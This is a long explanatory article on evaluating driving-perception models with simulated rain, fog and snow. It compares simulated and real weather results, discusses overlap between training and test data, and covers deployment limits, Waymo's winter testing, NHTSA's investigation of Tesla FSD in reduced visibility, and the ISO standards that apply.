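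No single rainfall rate would make the physical simulation match both results from real rain. In the simulation, the increase in depth error was roughly proportional to the rainfall rate, and the error tripled at 200 mm an hour, so the 19% increase in real rain corresponds to about 19 mm an hour. Matching the detector's loss in performance would take more than 200 mm an hour. This gap suggests that the simulation differs from the real photographs in kind as well as in strength.

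The physical program leaves out the gloom and lens drops in the real photographs, which may explain the difference. A drop on the lens can blur a whole car, and gloom reduces the car's contrast with the road. Both could easily affect a detector more than thin streaks do. The comparison does not show that the program simulates falling rain badly. Its results might be much closer to those in real rain for a camera behind a wiper in a heavy shower, where streaks are visible and the lens stays dry.

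### Do generated images predict better?

Tremblay and colleagues' results give only limited support to the idea that generative methods predict real results better, even though these methods can add gloom, wet roads and lens drops. Their CycleGAN was trained on the rainy nuScenes photographs, but its images lowered the detector's score about as much as physically simulated rain of 100 mm an hour. Real rain lowered the score more than even simulated rain of 200 mm an hour, so the CycleGAN images were probably too mild as well. However, CycleGAN is an old method, and newer generators produce far more convincing weather.

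Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, report a more favourable result with a diffusion model. They further trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on ordinary scenes from the segmentation networks' own domain, then used it to generate scenes in conditions absent from those images. The networks' performance on the generated scenes correlated strongly with their performance on real images outside the training distribution.

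One advantage of this approach is that the generator needs no photographs from the real test conditions. A generator trained on ACDC's snow images could predict ACDC scores well only because it had learned to reproduce the look of that dataset's camera and streets. Loiseau and colleagues avoid this by relying on what Stable Diffusion learned about other conditions in its original training. A developer with no snowy photographs could use the same approach.

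A high correlation between results on generated and real scenes may, like the one between ImageNet-C and ACDC, only show that better networks do better on both. It also doesn't establish that generated images predict real results better than simple corruptions do. To test that, researchers would have to run the same networks on simple, generated and real snow, and check how much each simulation improves on a prediction from clear-weather scores. Judgements of realism can't replace this comparison. The snow in ImageNet-C is crude, yet results on it had a correlation of 0.87 with results on real snow, so a more realistic simulation has little room to improve the ranking of networks in snow. It has much more room to improve in fog and at night, where the simple corruptions did badly, and in predicting the networks' actual scores.

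## What happens when a model is trained on the weather it will be tested in?

Training on simulated rain usually raises a model's score a lot in rain from the same simulator and much less in real rain. When Tremblay and colleagues trained a detector on their simulated rain, it regained about three quarters of the score it had lost in a simulated storm of 200 mm an hour, but only about a fifth of the score it had lost in real rain.

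The company with the pedestrian detector has good reason to train on simulated rain, since its labelled photographs all show clear days. But if it then tests the detector with the same simulator, a high score may mean either that the detector has learned to find people behind streaks and haze, or that it has learned to ignore the particular streaks this simulator produces. The physical rain program, for instance, builds its streaks from 200 recorded images, so a network is trained repeatedly on stretched copies of the same 200 shapes.

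### Preparing for new conditions or for a known one

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and to say so if they do. They built the benchmark to estimate how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on, as people handle a new Instagram filter on a photograph. Researchers may still use any other training images, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise.

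A company that expects rain would have to withhold useful training data to follow this rule. Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves cite earlier work that assumed the developer knew the corruptions beforehand and combined several networks, each specialised in one corruption. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) notes that a developer who knows the test corruptions can trivially adapt to them by adding them to the training set.

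The rule makes sense for estimating robustness to unforeseen shifts, but the company is preparing for a shift it anticipates and has no reason to leave rain out of training. Once the company trains on simulated rain, however, that rain becomes part of the training distribution. The score on new photographs with the same rain is then an ordinary held-out score, which estimates performance on further images from that simulator.

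### Learning one distortion at a time

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how far training on one distortion helps with others. They trained networks from scratch, each on a different distortion, to sort photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, car and chair. For comparison, people classified distorted photographs after seeing each for a fifth of a second. Each network beat the people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, that training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others.

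In the clearest failure, networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel.

Training on a wider mixture did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of eight kinds of images that left out one of the two noises. The networks did well on everything in the mixture but correctly classified only 11% to 14% of the images with the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise reached more than 70%.

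These networks are from 2018, the noise was strong, and none of the distortions was rain, fog or snow, so the company can't infer from the results how well training with one rain program prepares a detector for another. But the results do show that engineers can't judge by eye whether two programs are interchangeable for a network.

### Measuring the overlap between training and test

Mintun and colleagues found that a developer can follow the ImageNet-C rule and still train on something very close to a test corruption. They trained networks on photographs overlaid with shifted, sheared or rotated copies of themselves, then tested them on motion blur. The training images did not include motion blur, but the networks made far fewer errors on it than a network with ordinary training. A photograph overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred. Training on colour changes, which do not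 resemble blur, brought no improvement.

To measure such overlap, they used a network with ordinary training as a ruler. Write h(x) for the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer when it processes image x. An alteration t, such as a blur, shifts these numbers by an average of

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

Two alterations are similar if they shift the numbers in a similar way. The minimal sample distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

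the smallest value of |f(a) − F| over a large sample of training alterations a,

where F is the average shift that the test corruption causes. Suppose that the lists contain only two numbers and that fog shifts them by (3, 4). If a training method uses three alterations with shifts of (3, 3), (−5, 0) and (0, −6), the distances from fog are 1, 8.9 and 10.4, so the minimal sample distance is 1.

Mintun and colleagues chose the smallest distance instead of the average because a few similar training examples can be enough to lower the error. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. A developer who adds rain to only a small share of the training images may therefore make the matching rain test much easier.

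They then combined nine basic alterations in all 512 possible ways, trained a network with each combination and tested it on the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For twelve of the fifteen, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors when their training alterations were closer to the test corruption. Brightness was an exception, and the distance also failed to predict how AutoAugment, a published training method, performed in fog.

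Overlap can also come from the original training images, which is the objection in *LAION-C* to testing web-trained models on ImageNet-C.

### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If training methods score well because of overlap, they should do worse on corruptions that resemble neither the benchmark nor the training alterations. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard and several unusual kinds of noise. They adjusted the strengths so that both sets were about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new set.

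| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar set | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image changes, AugMix blends several altered copies of a photograph, and DeepAugment alters a network's internal representation of the image. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian looks as good as AugMix, but it loses nearly all its advantage on the dissimilar set. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that Patch Gaussian's gains are concentrated in the noise corruptions.

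Overlap is a more likely reason for the losses in the table than the new set being harder for any robust network. Mintun and colleagues checked this by testing five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra training data. Two had slightly higher errors on the new set, and three had lower ones.

A company that expects rain doesn't need a detector that handles sparkles and checkerboards, but the mechanism behind the finding matters to it. Mintun and colleagues expect training on an alteration to help in real conditions that affect a network similarly, and to help little otherwise, though they did not test this on real photographs. How realistic simulated rain looks to people may therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is for training.

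### Why training on noise can make fog harder

Training a network on one condition can also make it less accurate in another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with added random noise. (They are not the Yin and colleagues who edited photographs with a diffusion model in 2026.) The table compares the network's accuracy, averaged over five severities, with that of two other networks.

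| Images | Ordinary training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |

Training on noise raised accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points but lowered accuracy in fog by 18 points. Accuracy in snow rose slightly, so an average over the weather effects would hide much of the drop in fog.

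The proposed explanation is based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as the change from a bright sky to a dark road, and high frequencies are fine patterns, such as the texture of a coat. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

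For example, four neighbouring pixels might each have a brightness of 100. Noise might change them to 120, 80, 120 and 80, and fog might change them all to 140. A network that averages neighbouring pixels recovers the original 100 from the noisy image but gets 140 from the foggy one. On this account, noise training teaches a network to disregard fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog alters.

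To measure how far a corruption C consists of fine patterns, Yin and colleagues used the ratio

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²,

where C(x) − x is the change that the corruption makes to image x, and H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Noise training tended to help more as this ratio increased, and to do harm when it was low.

An experiment with ImageNet photographs supports the explanation. An ordinary network was 57.2% accurate in fog. Filtering out fine detail before the images reached the network reduced this to 40.3%. Filtering out only the broadest patterns raised it to 64.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point.

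But frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have helped it in fog if only frequency mattered. Instead, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of the information in photographs is in the low ones. Perhaps it also matters that fog shrinks the differences between pixels, whereas added noise does not.

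They also trained networks on all but one of the corruptions they could implement and tested them on the missing one. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, probably because the training set still included other kinds of noise. Accuracy in fog barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.6%, so a developer who expects fog can't rely on a mixture of other corruptions to prepare a network for it. Rain streaks are fine lines, so training on them might have the same side effect as training on noise. The company should therefore retest its detector in fog after training it on rain.

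### Fine-tuning on simulated rain

Tremblay and colleagues tested whether training on simulated rain helps models handle real rain. They fine-tuned existing models, continuing the training of networks that had already learned their task. Training from scratch with heavy or randomly chosen rain had failed, so they started with 1,000 photographs with simulated rain of 25 mm an hour, then moved to 50 and 100 mm an hour.

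In the physical simulation at 200 mm of rain an hour, fine-tuning raised the detector's score from 20.4 to 31.0 mAP, although the detector had not been trained on rain above 100 mm an hour. On hybrid images at 100 mm an hour, the score rose from 7.5 to 21.7. The next table gives the results on real nuScenes photographs. For depth, a lower error is better.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Detection, clear | Detection, real rain | Depth error, real rain |
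|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 16.3 | 3.53 |
| Physical rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 3.54 |
| CycleGAN | 32.3 | 18.1 | 3.40 |
| Hybrid | 30.6 | 19.7 | 3.29 |

The detector gained at most 3.4 points in real rain, compared with 10.6 and 14.2 in the two simulations. Tremblay and colleagues call the improvements "still quite modest". The segmentation network PSPNet improved more, from 18.7 to 25.6 after training on physical rain, but this result comes from only 25 rainy photographs.

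Training on physical rain helped the detector in real rain, which is surprising because the real photographs show gloom and drops on the lens but no falling rain. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that training on rain makes a network rely on more dependable features. The 1,000 extra street photographs may also have helped, since they were new to the detector. The comparison has no control in which the detector trains on the same photographs without rain. After training on physical rain, the clear-weather score rose by a point, which suggests some general improvement. But the hybrid images produced the same gain in real rain while lowering the clear-weather score, so the extra photographs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

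Training on physically simulated rain did not improve depth estimation. The network learns depth from the consistency between consecutive video frames, and a raindrop in one frame has no counterpart in the next. The same simulated rain can therefore help with one task without helping with another.

### Simulated and real training images on ACDC

More recent models also gain less from simulated weather than from real photographs. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) started with REIN, a segmentation network already trained on the clear photographs in ACDC. It then trained the network further on either simulated bad weather, made with a mixture of rule-based and generative methods, or ACDC's real bad-weather photographs. The table shows how many points of mIoU each set added on real test photographs.

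| Added training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Real | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +0.3 |

The simulated images helped most in clear weather and hardly at all in fog and rain. The average over all conditions rose by 1.4 points, but this is not evidence that the network became noticeably better in bad weather. The comparison somewhat favours the real photographs, because they also contain new cars and pedestrians, while the simulated images reuse existing scenes.

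Even when the photographs are real, training on the test weather doesn't always work best. Shapiro and colleagues trained the detector EVA-02 on ACDC's clear photographs plus real photographs from one other condition. The table gives its average precision.

| Added real photographs | Tested in fog | Tested in rain | Tested in snow | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 | 21.8 |
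| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 21.5 |
| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 44.5 | 21.8 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 37.4 | 24.5 |

In rain, in snow and at night, the detector scored highest after training on the same condition. In fog, however, it scored almost 7 points higher after training on snow or rain than after training on fog.

A detector may learn to cope with faint outlines better from snow and rain than from fog. But the photographs also differ in what they show. Shapiro and colleagues found that clear scenes in ACDC contain smaller and more difficult objects than the bad-weather scenes, which helps explain why the detector scores higher in fog than in clear weather. Similarly, the snow and rain photographs might contain more useful examples of cars and pedestrians than the foggy ones.

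Simulation can remove this difference by adding each kind of weather to the same photographs. When Shapiro and colleagues trained the detector on generated versions of ACDC's clear scenes, its score in real fog was 46.5 after training on generated fog, 47.2 after generated rain and 48.4 after generated night. Generated fog gave the lowest score of the three, even though all three sets contained the same objects. The gaps are much smaller than with real photographs, so differences in the objects may explain much of the original 7-point gap. The generated fog may also be a poor imitation of real fog.

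### Holding out weather types and strengths

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, kept some weather out of training. Their detectors find cars with a laser scanner and radar instead of a camera, so the scores are weak evidence about cameras, but the design would work for photographs too. They added simulated fog, snow and wet ground at three strengths to clear recordings from K-Radar, a dataset that also includes real bad weather. They trained one set of detectors on clear weather and the light version of all three effects, and another on clear weather and light fog only. The table gives the average precision of one detector, L4DR, with predicted and true boxes compared as seen from above.

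| Simulated test weather | Trained on light fog, snow and wet ground | Trained on light fog only |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 34.2 | 21.4 |
| Heavy snow | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| Light wet ground | 73.5 | 72.2 |
| Heavy wet ground | 67.1 | 69.1 |

Training on light snow raised the detector's score by about 12 points in heavy snow, which was not in its training data. Training on wet ground made little difference. A single result for "unseen weather" would have hidden this contrast, because how far a detector's score drops depends on which type of weather the tester leaves out of training.

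Li and colleagues then ran the same detectors on real rain, sleet, fog, snow and overcast weather. All four designs they compared scored 4.6 to 7.6 points higher on average after training on the three simulated effects than after training on light fog alone. One of the four did worse on a stricter score that also accounts for the height of the boxes. The results suggest that a broader simulation prepares detectors better for real weather, but they don't show how much simulation improves on training with clear weather alone, because the comparison includes no detector trained that way.

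The transfer from light to heavy snow was much less convincing in real weather. In real heavy snow, L4DR scored 30.6 after training on real light snow and 31.7 after training on real rain and sleet. The detector that Li and colleagues designed scored 37.9 and 35.9 respectively. Light snow was therefore hardly better preparation than rain and sleet. In a simulator, light and heavy snow come from the same formula with a different setting, while real snowfalls can also differ in flake size, wind and snow on the ground. The amount of training data may also have differed.

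With real recordings, a model's scores in different weather can differ because the scenes differ. L4DR, trained on clear weather, rain and sleet, scored 81.3 in real fog, which it had never seen, and 68.3 in clear weather. Fog can't have made the cars easier to find, so the foggy recordings must contain easier scenes. A tester who holds out a real weather type should therefore compare two models on the same recordings rather than one model's scores in two kinds of weather.

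### A test that separates the explanations

The company can find out what its detector has learned from simulated rain by training two copies on the same photographs for the same number of steps, one with simulated rain and one without. The difference between their scores is the effect of the rain, because both copies benefit equally from the photographs. Suppose the training rain comes from one program at 25, 50 and 100 mm an hour. The table gives invented results for three cases, as points of mAP gained over the copy trained without rain.

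| Test | Learned the program's artefacts | Learned to handle rain | Became more robust in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program, 50 mm/h | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Same program, 200 mm/h | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Different program, similar rain | +1 | +9 | +9 |
| Simulated fog and snow | 0 | +1 | +8 |
| Real rain | 0 | +8 | +8 |

Testing a detector at a rainfall rate it wasn't trained on can show whether it has adapted only to certain amounts of rain. But the same program generates the streaks for both training and testing, so the good results of Tremblay's detector at 200 mm an hour don't rule out that it learned the program's artefacts.

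Testing with a different program is more informative if the two programs work differently. Two physical programs that take their streaks from the same database share many artefacts, so it would be better to pair a physical program with a generative editor that learned from photographs of rain. The distance measure of Mintun and colleagues could show whether the two kinds of rain are too similar for the second to be a real test. If the detector improves with both programs but not in real rain, both programs probably leave something out, such as drops on the lens.

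Testing the detector in fog and snow shows whether training on rain has helped or harmed it in those conditions. A company that sells only in a rainy city may accept no improvement in fog and snow, but a loss like the 18 points after noise training would be a reason to add fog to the training set.

The test on real rain is the only one in the table that can show whether the training achieved its purpose. For that test to be valid, the company has to keep the real test photographs out of all training, including the training of any generator it uses to simulate rain. The test photographs should also come from different places and days than the training photographs, since neighbouring frames from the same drive are nearly identical.

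Repeated testing can weaken even this design. If engineers try twenty versions of the training rain and keep the one that scores best with the second program, they have fitted their choice to that program. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions, as is done with photographs, into two dissimilar sets, one for developing a model and one for the final test. The company could use the second program and some of its real rainy photographs to choose among versions, then test the selected version once with a third program and the remaining photographs.

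## How can these tests inform a decision to deploy?

Simulated-weather tests can help a developer decide when and where a system may operate. The maker of a driverless car can usually restrict the conditions it drives in, for example by allowing drizzle but not fog, and test results help the maker decide where to set the limit. They can't establish that the car is safe within that limit, because whether it crashes depends on the whole vehicle and, in some cars, on a human driver.

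### Setting limits on the weather

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. It can include limits on roads, speeds, times of day and weather. "Some rain" is too vague a limit, because nobody could tell from it whether a car may drive in a particular storm. Suppose the company's customer in the rainy city runs driverless taxis. The table gives an invented first version of the weather limits for those taxis.

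| Condition | Limit for operation | Settings to test |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | At most 25 mm an hour | 0, 5, 10, 25 and 35 mm an hour |
| Fog | Visibility of at least 150 metres | 600, 300, 150 and 100 metres |
| Light | Daylight, dusk and lit streets at night | All three, and an unlit street |

Each row includes a setting beyond the limit, because a car will sometimes be slow to detect worsening weather. Testers also need to test combinations of settings, since headlights reflect off a wet road at night but hardly matter at noon. The rain and light settings alone make 20 combinations, so it makes sense to start with those that are common according to local weather records.

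The limits must use quantities that the car or its operator can measure during a trip. A limit of 25 mm of rain an hour is of little use if the nearest rain gauge is ten kilometres away and reports once an hour.

They also depend on the vehicle's equipment. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to the car maker Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote explains that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may clear darkness. By this definition, the same shower could be harmless to a camera behind the windscreen but a serious problem for an exposed rear camera.

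A detection distance is easier to turn into a limit than an mAP. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay of t before it brakes and a deceleration of a, needs a stopping distance of

v·t + v²/(2a).

A taxi travelling at 50 km an hour on a wet road needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming a delay of half a second before braking and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If the detector reliably finds pedestrians only within 20 metres when fog reduces visibility to the 150-metre limit, the taxi must drive no faster than about 43 km an hour to stop in time. The operator can lower the speed in fog, tighten the visibility limit or ask for a better detector.

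### Weighting the results by local weather

Suppose that 90% of the taxis' driving is in clear weather, 8% in rain and 2% in fog, and that they meet pedestrians equally often in all three. The detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather, 6% in rain and 20% in fog.

| Weather | Share of driving | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 pedestrians met | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 180 | 67% |
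| Rain | 8% | 6% | 48 | 18% |
| Fog | 2% | 20% | 40 | 15% |
| All | 100% | 2.68% | 268 | 100% |

The overall miss rate of 2.68% is not much higher than the rate in clear weather, although the detector misses one in five pedestrians in fog. If the customer required only an overall rate below 3%, the miss rate in fog could rise to 36% before the detector failed the requirement.

Choosing a detector by its average miss rate can also lead to the wrong choice. A rival that misses 1.5% of pedestrians in clear weather, 6% in rain and 35% in fog has an overall miss rate of 2.53%. Its overall rate is lower than the first detector's because it is slightly better in clear weather, which is the most common, even though its miss rate in fog is 15 percentage points higher. The customer should therefore set a maximum miss rate for each condition as well as an overall one.

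Weighting is still useful for deciding what to improve first. Halving the miss rate in fog would prevent 20 of the 268 misses, while halving the rate in clear weather would prevent 90. But people who walk in fog face a much higher risk than others, and an operator can't justify that risk by pointing out that they are few.

Using the wrong weather frequencies changes the result considerably. If the taxis also serve a harbour district, where 10% of driving is in fog and 82% in clear weather, the overall miss rate is 4.12%, and fog accounts for almost half the misses. Annual averages can also mislead. If all of the city's fog comes in November, about 24% of that month's driving is in fog, and the miss rate for the month is 6.64%. The share of driving done in fog may also differ from the share of pedestrians encountered in fog. For example, fog that comes mainly between seven and nine in the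 morning coincides with children walking to school.

The miss rates are uncertain too, especially if they come from simulation, since simulated scores don't reliably match real ones. An operator can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation with higher miss rates. If the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in fog, the overall miss rate rises only to 3.08%, but few operators would still send out taxis in fog.

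Keeping the taxis parked when it is foggy lowers the miss rate for the remaining driving to 2.33%. This works only if the operator knows when it is foggy, because otherwise the taxis keep driving in the condition where their detector performs worst.

### From missed pedestrians to crashes

Even an accurate miss rate in real fog would not show how likely a car is to crash. Missing a child in the car's lane 15 metres ahead counts the same as missing an adult on the far pavement 80 metres away, though only the first is likely to cause a crash. Testers can partly correct for this by reporting misses separately for people in or near the car's path, at distances where the car has to react.

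How long an error lasts also matters. Suppose two detectors each miss an average of 20% of pedestrians per frame. One misses every pedestrian in every fifth frame, so at ten frames a second it never loses anyone for more than a tenth of a second. A tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, can bridge that gap. The other detector misses the same one of five pedestrians in every frame, so the car may hit that person.

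Separate photographs can't distinguish these two detectors, and altered video can do so only if the simulated weather changes over time as real weather does. If a program draws new rain streaks in every frame, a miss caused by a streak usually lasts only one frame, but a real drop on the lens can cover the same part of the image for several seconds.

Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, may detect what the camera misses. If the camera misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and the lidar misses 10%, then both miss 2% of pedestrians when their errors are independent, but 10% when the camera also misses everyone the lidar misses. Independence is a risky assumption because fog weakens laser light too. A test that adds fog to the camera images but leaves the lidar data clear would make the car look much safer than it is.

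Two studies of networks that steer a car found that scores on recorded images are an incomplete guide to driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla and colleagues, 2018) compared networks' errors on recorded images with how well they drove in a simulator. Two networks with identical errors on the images could differ dramatically in how they drove. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) found that tests on fixed images were too optimistic. Large errors on images always led to severe safety violations when the network controlled a simulated car, but many violations in the simulated drives had not shown up in the image tests.

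A steering error changes what the camera records next. A small error moves the car slightly towards the kerb, so the next image is less familiar to the model and the next error may be larger. A pedestrian detector doesn't steer, so its errors add up less directly, but a late detection still delays braking. A very bad score in simulated rain is therefore a stronger reason for the company to hold the detector back than a good score is to release it.

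### Waymo's preparation for winter

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tests the whole vehicle in addition to its perception software. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps in preparing the system for snow.

The first step is to describe the problem. Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout in the air, and from slush to icy patches on the road. Its cars have driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. That is very little compared with the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles Waymo cites for its whole system, which helps explain why it also wants simulated snow.

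In the second step, Waymo designs the system to cope with these conditions. The cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and slows the car when the tyres lose grip. An image test would not measure any benefit from the cleaning or the slower driving, although both could prevent crashes.

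The third step is validation on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On closed courses, engineers create extreme situations such as losing grip on ice. Simulation lets them keep testing in summer and cover rare events, such as the heavy snow in New Orleans in early 2025. In the fourth step, Waymo expands the service with guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions. The cars themselves collect weather data and share it with the fleet in the city, which addresses the problem of the distant rain gauge. The post does not give the operating limits, so an outsider can't tell how much snow would stop the service.

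In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative model for simulated driving. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a text instruction, move other road users, or send the simulated car along a different route from the recorded one. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record there.

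In a simulation where the car can react to the weather, engineers can find out whether it brakes in time for a pedestrian, and not only whether it detects one, as in tests on altered photographs. If the simulation also generates matching camera and lidar data, a fog test can include the fog's effect on both sensors instead of only the camera.

The result depends on whether the simulated camera images and lidar data are both accurate. Genie 3 learned from videos, and Waymo trained it further to extend what it had learned to lidar. Real snowflakes and fog droplets reflect some laser pulses before they reach an object. If the generated lidar data contains too few of these reflections, the simulated car will detect pedestrians whom a real car would miss, even if the camera images look convincing.

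Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic and shows examples with fog, rain, snow and a tornado. Neither post compares results in simulated weather with results in real weather, though both are company announcements, and Waymo may well have made such comparisons without publishing them. The posts therefore show that Waymo uses simulation to prepare for bad weather, but not that a car that does well in the simulation will do equally well on a snowy street.

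Waymo has the material for a convincing check of its simulated snow. It could use the world model to add snow to clear-weather recordings of a street, then compare the results with real drives along the same street in snow. The most useful measures to compare would be the distance at which the car detects people and how often it brakes too late.

### Tesla's cameras in fog, dust and glare

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance system. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor. The regulator calls this software a degradation detection system.

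The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

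In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also cites Tesla's April 2025 statement that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

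Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these vehicles drove with FSD in fog, dust or glare. The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so those figures alone will not be enough to calculate a crash rate for fog.

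The letter shows more of what a regulator wants to know. In it, the regulator asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the visibility or fog density in each test. The regulator also asks which conditions FSD recognises and continues to drive in, which make it hand control to the driver, and which it can't recognise. Tesla must say how long FSD takes to detect a problem and how much time passes between the warning and the handover.

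A developer could use simulated fog to prepare answers to some of these questions. Suppose engineers add more and more fog to video of a car approaching a stopped lorry. Once visibility falls below 150 metres, the system detects the lorry too late to stop, but the warning appears only below 100 metres. Between those values, the car can't stop in time and gives no warning. The test would reveal this gap without endangering anyone, although the engineers would need real fog to confirm where it begins and ends.

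Developers can't simply make the warning more sensitive, because that can also increase false alarms. If 2% of driving is in fog, and the system warns in 95% of foggy minutes and 3% of all others, about 61% of the minutes with a warning are false alarms. Drivers may learn to ignore the warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its counts of correct and false detections, and for the number of examples with fog, glare and dust in its training and test data. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The alert's design can determine whether a driver brakes, but it doesn't affect a perception score.

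NHTSA also lists public claims about FSD and asks whether they are accurate. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has no reason to take over in fog, so such claims can undermine any limits the engineers set.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question on false alarms and unnecessary braking to 23 September. NHTSA still refers to an alleged defect. Transport Topics reports that the engineering analysis could become the basis for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an October account of the investigation, mentions no outcome.

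### Standards and law

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when no part is broken, such as a working camera that can't make out a pedestrian in fog. Developers who follow it must look for weaknesses in the system and "triggering conditions", the circumstances in which a weakness could lead to dangerous behaviour. They must then assess the risk, reduce it if necessary (for example, by restricting the ODD), and test the system in known hazardous situations. They must also search for unknown hazardous situations and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

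ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose data that fits those requirements, test the system against them and present the evidence in a structured safety argument. The taxi company would need to explain why its simulated rain is good enough to support its conclusion. Neither document sets a minimum score in rain or fog, and both are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

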